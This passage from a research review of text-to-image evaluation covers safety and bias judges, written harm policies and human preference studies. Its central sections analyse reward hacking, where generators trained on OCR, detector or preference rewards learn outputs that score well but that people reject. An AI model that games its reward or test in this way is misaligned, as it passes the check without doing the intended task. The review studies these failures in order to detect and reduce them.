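| Women compared with men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters compared with White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z compared with Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics "a crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but the raters in their data also differed a lot within each group. Reliability was 0.25 among women and 0.26 among Black raters, barely higher than among all raters. It was higher in some narrower groups, reaching 0.33 among Black raters of Generation Z. A balanced panel therefore brings in views that a uniform panel would miss, but one person can't speak for a whole group.

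Small differences can still change which images pass a review. Rastogi and colleagues simulated reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images selected for possible bias or stereotyping, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably flag 24 to 28 images (about 5% to 6%) that the other raters would pass.

The researchers chose images that had divided earlier reviewers, so these figures don't describe ordinary images. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had agreed to view harmful content, so people who avoid such material weren't included.

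The researchers also asked a small VLM to rate the images from each group's perspective. The correlation between its ratings and that group's was 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the prompt did not mention a group. But only the prompts that named a group included an explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the improvement may come from that explanation rather than any insight into the groups.

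### How well do automatic judges handle safety and bias?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, tested whether automatic judges prefer the safer of two images. For violent or shocking content, they generated one image from a harmful prompt and another from the same prompt without its one or two most toxic words. For sexual content, they covered the offending part of an existing image with something harmless.

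In the bias test, each judge scored pictures of different people on how likely each person was to have a certain occupation or education. A judge passed if its score barely changed with the person's characteristics, such as age, race or gender.

| Judge | Safety, ties excluded | Safety, ties counted as errors | Bias test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 97.6% | 26.5% | 79.0% |
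| Gemini Ultra | 95.1% | 13.1% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.9% | 13.4% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% | 24.8% | 83.7% |
| PickScore | 42.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% |
| HPS v2.1 | 41.3% | 18.8% | 55.0% |
| ImageReward | 38.7% | 24.9% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o preferred one image in only about a third of the pairs, though it was right whenever it did. As a reward, it would give no signal on the rest. The three preference models at the bottom of the table ranked the more harmful image higher more often than not, perhaps because it matched the request better. Training on human choices evidently did not make them favor the less harmful image, even though ImageReward's annotators had rated harmlessness.

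The bias results are harder to interpret, because a judge that gave every picture the same score would always pass. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small VLM, did best on bias but no better than guessing on safety, so its even scores may only mean that it detected little in the pictures.

These judges are now old, and newer VLMs may well do better. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) again found VLMs more accurate than small scoring models on safety and bias in *MJ-Bench*, the extended version of the benchmark. But the safety pairs were built to have one right answer, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a judge can handle the images in DIVE, on which people disagree.

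### Can a written policy settle the matter?

Some researchers argue that harm becomes checkable once developers write down exactly what they prohibit. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this. In its method, a language model rates how objective each rule is and rewrites the rule until it scores at least 9 out of 10. Another step splits each rule into yes/no conditions. For example, a rule against fatal injuries requires a visible person or animal, a bloody injury, and signs that death is imminent. An image breaks the rule only if a vision-language model finds that all the conditions hold.

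One rule prohibited people in swimwear from spreading their legs "in a suggestive way". Wang and colleagues replaced this phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees, and accuracy rose from 74% to 98%. Across the whole policy, their method reached 94.8% with the largest VLM they tested. The same VLM reached 85.5% when given the entire policy in one query, and 71.8% when asked only whether the content was unsuitable for public viewing.

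A written policy also makes the standard visible and easy to change. Without one, what counts as harmful depends on which judge is chosen. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label a set of chatbot replies that came without detailed guidelines, and any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

The opposing view is that writing the policy is the human judgment. The rewritten rules support this view, because they became precise partly by prohibiting different things from the original rules. An artistic swimmer doing the splits breaks the 90-degree rule, though few people would call the picture suggestive. Other rules prohibit any image of a person taking a bath, or of two people touching while lying on a bed, which would include a parent comforting a sick child. Wang and colleagues let users adjust details such as the angle, but no measurement can determine which angle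 is right. They also generated the test images from the rewritten rules, so the 94.8% measures how well the VLM applies those rules, not how well the rules capture harm.

Exceptions can make a policy more sensible, but they bring back some of the vagueness. *FVH-Bench* (2026) gives each type of harmful image three necessary conditions and a benign exception, which a judge assesses separately. Its principles allow "legitimate education", but someone still has to decide what is legitimate.

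Policies also miss cases that their writers did not foresee, such as the chatbot that changed the subject instead of refusing. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values. Once people have made that choice, a verifier can apply it to similar cases, but it can't show that the choice was right.

The evidence for written policies is strongest for nudity and graphic violence, where much of what people object to is visible in the image, and weakest for bias. Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with reviewers trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The trained reviewers and both classifiers missed many of the bias cases that DIVE's raters considered harmful. The trained reviewers and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent cases.

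The selection of images exaggerates the trained reviewers' failures. A majority of them had flagged about 53% of the original collection, but only 24% of the images chosen for DIVE. Still, bias is hard to capture in a rule for single images. For DIVE's prompt "a group of typical scientists", a picture of five White men may break no rule by itself, but a generator that draws only White men reinforces a stereotype. A program could count who appears across many images, but people would first have to agree on what a fair mix is.

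## How do models exploit the checks they are trained on?

Training a generator on a check makes it produce more of whatever scores well, including pictures that the check accepts but people would reject. A check that is right about 99% of the generator's output before this training can therefore be wrong about most of its output afterward.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign with the ten-letter word "BOOKSELLER", and the reward is the share of letters that OCR reads correctly. Suppose also that the generator starts out drawing three kinds of picture. Half show the right word on a sign in a street, but OCR misreads one letter because the sign hangs at an angle, so they score 0.9. Another 49% have four wrong letters and score 0.6. The last 1% fill the picture with huge block capitals. OCR reads these perfectly, so they score 1, but people reject them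 because there is no shop.

If a score of 0.8 or more counts as a pass, OCR and people disagree only about the huge capitals, so their agreement is 99%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, restate a standard result for what training with a KL penalty would produce if it worked perfectly:

$$p_{\text{after}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{before}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward of image $x$, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the example.

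| Penalty strength β | Misspelt | Huge capitals | Right word on a sign | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 5% | 91% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 13% | 87% | 0.91 |
| 0.025 | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0.95 |
| 0.0125 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1.00 |

A weaker penalty lets the generator move further from its starting version. At first this mostly removes misspellings, and the share of pictures that people would accept rises from 50% to 91%. Once the misspellings are nearly gone, the main remaining difference in reward is between 0.9 and 1, and the wrong pictures get the higher reward. The average reward rises in every row.

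The huge capitals become dominant because they score higher than the correct signs. If OCR gave both kinds 0.9, both would grow by the same factor and the capitals would never exceed 2%. The most dangerous errors are therefore bad images that a check scores above good ones. Equal scores still carry some risk, because real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and a model may learn one trick that works for every prompt more easily than many correct drawings.

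The advantage calculation can make this worse by magnifying small differences in score. If a group of four images contains three correct signs that score 0.9 and one picture of huge capitals that scores 1, the advantages are −0.58 for each correct sign and +1.73 for the capitals. Training then makes the correct signs less likely. The advantages would be the same if the gap were only 0.001, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking late in training, when all the images in a group score nearly the same.

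In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the rise and fall in true quality in language models, calling it "overoptimization". They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to match its outputs. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. Ban and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained their generator on a preference model alone.

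Gao and his colleagues studied learned reward models, but checks with a definite right answer have the same problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a language model's average reward can rise while its performance on the intended task declines, because the model produces more and more of the errors that the verifier accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage in a setting where programs can compute the true reward exactly. It compared training on the exact reward with training on seven verifiers, each built with a defect in a single stage. One verifier that was too lenient reduced the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second lenient verifier caused a larger reduction.

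GenEval's known errors are mostly rejections of good images. These errors also steer training, because the generator moves towards the kinds of good image that the check recognises. In the example, OCR has trouble with slanted signs, which puts the correct pictures at a disadvantage.

### A detector and a text reader as rewards

The Flow-GRPO experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much training on these checks can improve or damage a model. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards in separate runs: GenEval's detector, OCR and PickScore. They trained with and without a KL penalty, then tested the results on new prompts for the same task. To look for damage elsewhere, they also generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of ordinary prompts, and scored them with automatic measures of quality and preference. These included DeQA, a model trained to rate image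 quality; Aesthetic Score, a small network that predicts visual appeal; and UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to score images.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
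| OCR | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Both versions score 0.95 on GenEval, the training reward, even though one has lost much of its image quality. A crude picture can satisfy GenEval's rules as well as a good one. OCR training did less damage, perhaps because correcting the letters on a sign requires smaller changes than rearranging a scene.

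The higher GenEval score seems to reflect some real improvement. Liu and colleagues trained one version on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where its score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Another version, trained to draw two to four objects, improved from 0.13 to 0.48 when asked for five or six. The same detector scored these tests, so the generator may have learned to draw in a way that suits the detector. But the simplest explanation is that it learned to count and arrange objects better and, without the penalty, also learned to neglect everything else.

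When PickScore training ran without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. The table can't show this failure. Three of the four measures of quality and preference were slightly lower than with the penalty, but all four were higher than before training. Measures that score one image at a time can't detect the problem, because each near-copy may look good. Someone has to compare several images for the same prompt to find it.

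### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty worked well in these experiments. At each denoising step, it compares the direction the trained model moves the picture with the direction the original model would have moved it, and grows with the square of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty has a different effect from stopping training early. With a well-chosen penalty, the generator reached about the same reward as without one and kept its image quality, but took longer to train.

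The penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It discourages both a correct fourth giraffe and a missing background, and it works only because the reward for the giraffe outweighs it. If an exploit raises the reward as much as a real improvement does, the penalty favors the improvement only if the improvement requires a smaller change. Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

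Developers also have to choose the penalty's strength separately for each task. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, at several strengths. For OCR, training was stable at a setting of 12, while a setting of 6 raised the reward quickly and then ruined the pictures. A developer who watched only the reward would have chosen the wrong setting. For GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and training collapsed only at 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that GenEval needs a weaker penalty because the generator has to change whole layouts.

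The damage also depends on the training method. Shao and colleagues used the same rewards and starting model as Liu and colleagues did for Flow-GRPO, again without a KL penalty, but estimated how much each denoising step contributed to the result. They also made the advantage depend on an image's absolute reward as well as its rank in the group. Their generator scored 0.97 on GenEval, and its DeQA score was 3.45, compared with 2.77 for Flow-GRPO. For OCR, the DeQA score was 3.98, compared with 3.66. Both of their DeQA scores are still below the starting model's 4.07, and the method has to calculate a reward at every denoising step instead of once per image.

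Part of the trouble may come from the training images. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) shows that the randomness Flow-GRPO adds at every step leaves visible grain in the finished image, so the evaluator scores grainy images that no user would receive. When Wang and Yu changed the sampling to remove the grain, training with preference models reached higher rewards. Training with detector-based rewards became faster but ended at about the same reward, so grain seems to mislead preference models more than detectors.

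### Text that swamps the picture

Huge lettering like that in the example also appears in real training. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward, the lettering grew until it crowded out the scene. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all its geographical features. In another, a generator trained with their own method wrote the requested words correctly but at a steep slant, and the picture scored only 0.5 on OCR. The Flow-GRPO version scored 1 with straighter, larger words, but the rest of the picture was worse.

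Twenty-one people were asked to pick the best image in each of 20 sets. Each set had one image from the original generator and three from trained versions. The first column of numbers in the table gives the OCR score of each version.

| Version | OCR score | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
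| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 13.8% | 7.1% |

When asked which image had the most accurate text, people called a tie between the trained versions 82.6% of the time. The rise in OCR score from 0.87 to 0.95 thus brought little visible improvement, while people's liking for the pictures fell by about half. Twenty sets are a small sample, and people may overlook a single wrong letter in a long text, so the later version could still be slightly more accurate.

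GDRO, the method behind the second version, generates 16 images per prompt in advance, scores them once, and trains the model to favour the higher-scoring ones. It doesn't reward new images that the model generates during training. This probably explains some of the model's resistance to hacking, because the model can't move step by step towards ever larger letters. It also means the model can't find good solutions that were missing from the original set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

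To follow the damage during training, they combined the OCR score with the average $\hat u$ of three UnifiedReward ratings:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

For Flow-GRPO, the OCR score rose from 0.87 to 0.95 between steps 160 and 400, while the corrected score fell from 0.55 to 0.48. GDRO's corrected score reached 0.57 but also fell if training went on too long. The corrected score is a useful warning but not an independent one, since Wang and colleagues could adjust it for GenEval only because they had looked at the pictures. They had to leave out UnifiedReward's rating of fit to the prompt, because it kept rising as the pictures turned into nearly flat drawings. GenEval's prompts don't mention any details, so an image without details still fits them.

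### Letters that OCR repairs

OCR software is built to recover words from imperfect documents. If a letter lacks a stroke, good software guesses the letter from the rest of the word. This is useful for scanned books, but when OCR supplies a training reward, a malformed letter can go unpenalized. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TextPecker* that OCR software and VLMs read malformed letters as correct ones and skip badly blurred text.

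The table shows how well different models found malformed characters in generated images. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that were right with the share of flawed images it found, and a perfect score is 1. A detection counted as right if the model flagged about as many characters as human annotators had marked.

| Reader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, an OCR program | 0.000 | 0.024 |
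| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| TextPecker, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 |

PP-OCRv5's zero is unsurprising, because ordinary OCR cannot report that a letter is malformed. The VLMs were explicitly asked to report malformed letters and still missed most of them, though these models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. TextPecker had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test, about 1.4 million text samples. People annotated almost half of these by hand, so fixing the flaw in the automatic check began with a large amount of human labelling. A program made the rest, partly by deleting, swapping or adding strokes in Chinese characters.

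TextPecker's reward combines a score for the right words with a score for well-formed characters. The word score pairs each requested word with its closest match in the image and penalises any words left over. A sign that prints "COFFEE" twice would get 0.5, which is more sensible than the 0 and 1 given by the two simpler OCR rules. The character score is 1 minus five times the share of malformed characters, so one bad character in a 20-character text lowers it to 0.75, and four lower it to 0.

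With FLUX.1-dev, the share of well-formed characters rose from 67.2% before training to 97.6% with an OCR reward and 98.8% with TextPecker. Ordinary OCR removed most of the malformed characters even though it can't detect them directly, probably because they often cause misreadings. TextPecker halved the share that were still malformed, from 2.4% to 1.2%. It made a larger difference to the score for getting the words right, which rose from 0.602 to 0.719. About a third of that gain came from better word matching, which also works with ordinary OCR.

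TextPecker itself supplied these scores, so a generator trained on it may have learned to raise them in ways that people wouldn't notice. It is also less accurate on heavily stylised fonts, where it can mistake an intended flourish for a defect. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, its F1 score fell from 0.752 for normal text to 0.571 for extreme styles. A generator trained on it might therefore avoid decorative lettering even when the prompt asks for it. Even a more accurate verifier of this kind would check only the text. Zhu and colleagues say that training on text rewards alone inevitably harms the rest of the picture, and they added PickScore and an aesthetic score to limit the damage.

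### Every reward leaves its own mark

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of reward on one generator, Janus-Pro. The rewards came from HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a VLM trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt.

| Reward | What improved | What the generator drifted towards |
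|---|---|---|
| HPS | Preference and aesthetic scores | Oversaturated colours, vivid backgrounds, poorer placement of objects |
| Grounding DINO | Detection of the requested objects | Simple scenes with the object in the centre, less variety and realism |
| ORM | Fit to the prompt | Much the same as with the detector |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both, more moderately | Still too colourful and unrealistic |

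Preference models are no safer than checks. They learn from people's choices that colourful images tend to win, but those choices may include few images as garish as the ones a generator can learn to make. Ban and colleagues found other exploits, including meaningless, unrequested text and photorealism in pictures that were supposed to be cartoons.

All four of Hong and colleagues' set-ups also produced distorted objects. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. An evaluator got 1 point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

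| Evaluator | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

The detector and HPS have similar accuracy but fail differently. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since it can still recognise a chair with five legs as a chair. When its scores differed, the undistorted image scored higher 78% of the time. As a reward, the detector mostly provides no pressure against distortion. HPS never gave a tie, and it scored the undistorted image higher only slightly more than half the time, so in many groups it would give the distorted image the higher reward.

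The table also weakens the evidence that a KL penalty preserves quality. Liu and colleagues looked for damage using measures that included DeQA, Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. On these pairs, DeQA did no better than guessing and Aesthetic Score did worse. DeQA does respond to a general loss of quality, so a fall from 4.07 to 2.77 clearly indicates a problem, but a score of 4.01 doesn't show that the generator still draws hands and rackets correctly.

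### A detector for distortions, and several rewards at once

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a VLM to say whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. The researchers started with a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. A program repeatedly showed a language model the cases that the VLM got wrong with the current question, had it rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. This took far less labelling than TextPecker. ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 isn't quite comparable with the others' because it is the only evaluator in the table that the researchers tuned to make this distinction.

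They then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the realism of the results for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | Small model, alone | Small model, with ArtifactReward | Large model, alone | Large model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
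| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The small model became more realistic in every case, even without ArtifactReward, which seems to conflict with the claim that all these rewards lead to implausible pictures. The large model started out more realistic, and training on HPS or the detector alone made it less so. This suggests that exploitation hardly shows in a weak generator's average realism because the generator has so much room to improve, while a stronger generator has more realism to lose.

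Using ArtifactReward with HPS lowered the large model's aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the images may have improved, but the ratings came from GPT-4o and don't show whether people would agree. ArtifactReward also got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, so a generator trained on it for long enough could learn to produce the distortions it misses.

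Combining rewards helps because an image has to score well on all of them, and a trick that works on one may fail on another. For example, an image won't score well with a detector on colour alone, or on HPS with just a plain object in the centre. But combining rewards can't help when they all miss the same flaw. T2I-R1 already combined four rewards, and its images still became more realistic when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward.

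Adding a check to a reward doesn't necessarily make it safer, and an unreliable check may even do harm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a test of visual evidence to the reward for models that answer questions about images. When the test looked for keywords, the rate of reward hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. When a vision-language model judged the evidence, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two tests ran on different tasks, safety questions and charts, so the difference may not be due to reliability alone.

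Special detectors are also limited because someone has to discover an exploit before building a detector for it. Ban and colleagues wrote theirs for faults they had already observed, and use them to cancel part of the preference reward. Some faults are visible only by comparison, so their detector for cartoons that have become too photographic compares each image with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. A new exploit would go unnoticed until a person looked at the images. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that in simplified learning problems, using audits to correct the reward reduced hacking and made more answers correct. Regular inspection during training may therefore help more than another fixed detector.

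### Can a generator exploit a program that measures pixels?

VVR, the set of pixel programs by Li and colleagues, contains no learned model whose mistakes a generator could exploit. It also tests for unrequested objects, so a generator cannot pass by filling the canvas with shapes until some happen to meet the requirements.

But a program without learned parts can still have gaps. Because its thresholds are fixed, an image with faint clutter in the background could pass the test for unrequested objects. A test that compares average positions can also pass an image with a misplaced shape. A generator may never learn to exploit these gaps, but the reward would not penalize it for doing so.

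The narrow subject matter probably protects against exploits more than the exactness of the code does. The program measures most properties of a picture of flat shapes on a plain background, so training can damage little else. Training is also far from exhausting the legitimate ways to raise the score. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium solved 2.8% of the VVR benchmark before training and 28.3% afterwards, and training may favor exploits more as the remaining tasks get harder.

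A clear advantage of programs is that people can read them. If a generator starts to add faint clutter, a developer can find the contrast threshold responsible, change it, and run the new version on every earlier image. A detector that mistakes a toothbrush for a bird has no such line of code to correct.

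## Do people prefer models trained on checks?

Rewards and automatic quality scores can both mislead, so the direct test is to show people images from the trained generator and another generator side by side and ask which they prefer. Many projects use a VLM as the judge instead, so it matters whether people or a VLM judged each comparison. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained generator won, and 50% means it did no better than the other generator.

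### Training on coloured shapes

The best result from training on checks alone comes from VVR, the pixel programs that measure coloured shapes. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 96,000 VVR tasks, with no human ratings in the reward. The model solved 28.3% of the VVR benchmark after training, up from 2.8%. Its GenEval score, which depends on pictures of real objects, rose from 0.616 to 0.729. Its lettering accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.587, although the VVR scenes contain no text.

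Other rewards did not carry over as well. A version trained only on OCR scored 0.962 on lettering but 0.625 on GenEval. A version trained on GenEval 2, whose prompts name real objects, scored 0.688 on GenEval. The VVR version's lead over the GenEval 2 version came mainly from position and counting, which the shape tasks train.

Three annotators then compared images from the VVR version and the original generator without knowing which was which. They judged images for 40 prompts from each of five sets and could call a tie, which counted as half a win.

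| Prompts | Win rate, judged by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| VVR shapes | 93.3% | 86.7–98.3 |
| GenEval 2 | 78.8% | 67.5–88.8 |
| DrawBench | 75.0% | 65.4–84.2 |
| Lettering | 69.6% | 58.3–80.4 |
| GenEval | 62.9% | 50.4–75.0 |
| **The four sets other than VVR** | **71.6%** | **65.9–77.1** |

The prompts in three of the four other sets mostly ask for things a check can test, such as counts, colours and words. This favours a generator trained to follow instructions precisely. DrawBench is more varied, so its 75.0% is the best sign that people also prefer the results on other kinds of prompts.

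Training on flat shapes affected the generator's style. For one DrawBench prompt, it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. The average aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.517 to 5.483, and the score from the preference model HPSv2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294. The score from the newer HPSv3 rose from 7.689 to 8.275. The annotators evidently thought the gain in accuracy outweighed any loss of beauty.

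More training on shapes did not always improve other pictures. A version trained on more complex scenes solved 46.6% of the VVR benchmark. It scored lower than the first version on GenEval (0.709) and HPSv3 (7.997), but higher on GenEval 2.

Li and colleagues also trained a generator on an equal mixture of VVR and GenEval 2 prompts. People preferred it to a generator trained on GenEval 2 alone in 58.6% of comparisons outside VVR (interval 52.6% to 64.6%). Training on the mixture restored the vase's shading and raised the aesthetic score and HPSv2.1 above their starting values.

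These results show that checks can improve a generator in people's judgment without new human ratings. The annotators never compared the VVR version with a generator trained on human choices, so the results don't show whether checks work better than a preference model. The original generator also had a lot of room for improvement.

### Better lettering, worse pictures

Training on checks alone can also make people like a generator less. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with an OCR reward and had experts compare its images with the original generator's, judging aesthetics, fit to the prompt and image quality separately. OCR accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but the experts rated the trained generator lower on aesthetics and image quality.

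Mao and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second reward for similarity to reference images generated with Qwen-Image, a stronger model. OCR accuracy again reached 0.91, and the experts preferred the new version to the one trained on OCR alone in 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics. They also preferred it to the original generator in 77.6% of comparisons on fit to the prompt, but still found its images slightly less attractive.

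This seems to contradict the VVR result, but the training differed in more than the type of check. Li and colleagues used a KL penalty. The OCR version that the experts judged apparently had none, since Mao and colleagues list a separate version with the penalty, which had an OCR accuracy of only 0.80. The difference in training pictures may also have contributed. OCR training uses pictures with text, where larger and plainer letters can take space from the scene, while VVR training uses shapes on plain backgrounds and may change other pictures less.

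Training on a preference model did not guarantee quality either. When Mao and colleagues trained the generator on PickScore alone, the experts rated its image quality below that of the original generator.

The researchers also trained a small classifier, built on the image model DINO, to tell the Qwen-Image references from the generator's own pictures, and rewarded the generator for pictures that resembled the references. This reward used neither stated requirements nor human votes. The experts preferred the resulting version to the original on all three criteria, choosing it in 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. Because the generator learns to imitate the look of a stronger one, the method would probably be less useful for improving the strongest generators.

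### Checks combined with human preferences

If checks improve faithfulness and preference models improve appearance, training on both should work better than training on either alone. In Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and their dependency-aware checklist together. They collected 1,899 votes comparing the resulting model with six others. Voters had to choose one image and could not see the verdict of the VLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

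| Rival | Votes | Win rate, judged by people | Win rate, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Trained on PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Fine-tuned on its own best images | 211 | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Trained on four preference and quality models | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% |

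The comparison with PickScore matters most here because it measures what the checklist added to a preference model. The model trained with the checklist had a 56.2% win rate, but with 274 votes the approximate 95% interval is 50% to 62%. Its lead over the original generator is equally small but more certain, because that comparison had nearly three times as many votes.

Adding more models of human preference did not have the same effect as adding the checklist. The version trained on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward together lost to the combined version in 70.2% of votes. It also lost to the original generator when judged by Gemini. The four models may reward similar kinds of visual appeal, in which case using them together would strengthen a shared bias.

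The competing model fine-tuned on its own images follows *DreamSync* (2023), an early method that combined the two kinds of signal by filtering. DreamSync generates eight images per prompt, keeps those that score above 0.9 on faithfulness questions and above 0.6 on aesthetics, and fine-tunes the generator on them. Because an image must pass both thresholds, a high aesthetic score can't make up for a missing object.

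The AI judge, Gemini, is a reasonable guide to which version is better, but a poor guide to the size of its lead. Gemini and the voters favoured the same side in all six comparisons, though Gemini gave the combined version a larger lead in five of them. In the comparison with HPSv3, the difference was 14 points.

### The Arena recipe

The 2026 post-training recipe by Ban and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to combine the signals. They started from FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator with 32 billion parameters. They combined the faithfulness checklist and the constraint questions with either PickScore or a preference model they trained on votes from the public Arena leaderboard.

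The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 real prompts. AI judges decided every comparison. Each column heading lists the judge first, then the preference model used in training.

| Training reward | Gemini, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
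| Both | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Both, plus constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, plus detectors for known exploits | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

Training on faithfulness alone clearly made the generator worse. Its images lost detail and sometimes left out the style or scenery specified in the prompt. FLUX.2-dev already made attractive pictures, so there was more room for its images to get worse than there was for those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model Li and colleagues trained on shapes. Training on both rewards beat training on either alone in all four columns, so this is the most reliable result in the table.

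The benefit of the constraint questions is less certain. They added 5.3 points in the first column and 7.4 in the last, but only 0.4 in each of the other two. On 791 prompts from a different benchmark, with Gemini again as the judge, they raised the win rate from 55.6% to 56.3%.

Including both kinds of reward is not enough. Ban and colleagues also tested an existing recipe that used preference models throughout training and added GenEval and OCR rewards at separate stages. Its outputs won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 39.6% of those judged by GPT-5.4.

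### Putting the rewards on one scale

A checklist returns a share between 0 and 1, while a preference model's scores have no fixed range. If a program simply adds them, the reward with the larger spread dominates. Ban and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately before adding them:

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

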